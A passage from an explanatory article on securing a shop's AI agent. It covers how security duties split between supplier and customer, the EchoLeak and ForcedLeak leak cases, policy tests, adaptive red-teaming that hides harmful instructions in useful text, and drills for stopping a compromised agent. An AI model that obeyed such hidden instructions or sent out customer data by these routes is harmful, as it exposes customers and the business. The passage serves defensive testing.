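Suppliers emphasise how customers configure and use their products. According to OpenAI's guide, the division of security work depends on who runs the agent. If a provider runs the platform, it does more to secure the service, keep customers' data separate and protect any credentials it stores. The customer still decides who may use the agent, what data the agent can reach and which actions need approval. A customer that runs the agent itself also manages the runtime, credentials and access controls, while the provider mainly supplies the model. In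 either case, under the guide, whoever deployed the agent is responsible for the outcome. The guide is advice to customers rather than a contract, and OpenAI benefits from this division of responsibility.

Both sides are partly right, and the EchoLeak and ForcedLeak cases suggest how to divide the work between supplier and customer. Microsoft's customers could not see that a link filter inside Copilot missed some formats, and Salesforce's customers did not control the list that contained an expired domain. Only the suppliers could repair those flaws. Willison reports that suppliers promptly fixed almost all the similar leaks he has collected, usually by closing the route the data took. But suppliers can't do this for a customer who combines tools from several sources, because no one supplier controls the whole route. The shop combines a model, a payment service, a mail system and a courier's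 tool, so it has to examine the combination itself.

Mira can settle some of this before buying by asking the supplier which logs the shop will receive after an incident, how quickly the shop can revoke the agent's access and whether the supplier will warn it before a tool changes. OpenAI's guide says customers should understand what evidence the provider can supply for the controls it operates. ETSI recommends that companies get assurance from any outside party responsible for a risk, and that their cloud contracts support the standard's requirements. If the supplier can't answer Mira's questions, the shop is left with a risk that nobody has accepted.

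### Testing the threat model

The finished table contains many claims, such as "the proxy returns only the logged-in customer's orders", and the shop can test most of them.

In a policy test, a developer bypasses the model and sends calls straight to the proxy, as an attacker with full control of the agent would, then compares each decision with the table. The proxy should allow a refund of 100 euros but not one of 100.01. The 21st refund of the day should wait for a person, even if it arrives at the same instant as the 20th. A lookup of somebody else's order should return nothing. These tests run in seconds, so the shop can repeat them whenever anybody edits a rule.

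Adaptive red-teaming tests the system with the model back in place. OpenAI's guide recommends hiding harmful instructions in otherwise useful text and tracing each attempt through to the affected system, which shows whether the proxy blocked it or a payment went out. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills. A team with no experience can practise first on FinBot, an application OWASP built for such exercises. At the shop, the testers should report the most money and data they obtained in a day as well as their success rate, since the head of finance signed for an amount.

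The shop can test its people with a drill in which a tester opens the decoy customer's record at three in the morning. It then measures how long they take to notice, stop the agent and revoke its access. OpenAI's guide treats stopping and revoking as separate steps, because ending a task may not cancel a token that another service already holds. The shop's tokens last 15 minutes, so a thief might have that long left after the agent has stopped. The guide recommends rehearsing the response to a compromised tool and to an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving an agent broad autonomy. It also recommends writing down in advance what has to happen before a stopped agent may resume work.

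The table also goes out of date. OpenAI's guide calls for a new review when an agent gets new tools, data, autonomy or a new place to run, and when an existing tool gains an action after an update. The number of combinations grows faster than the number of tools. With n tools there are

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

pairs, so the shop's five tools form ten pairs and a sixth adds five more.

Suppose the sixth is the courier's tool for requesting a delivery photograph, which takes a free-text message to the driver. The tool looks harmless by itself, but combined with the order lookup it gives the agent a new way to send a customer's data to someone outside the shop, a few weeks after Mira's team removed free-text e-mail. The team could replace the message with a fixed request for a photograph before connecting the tool.
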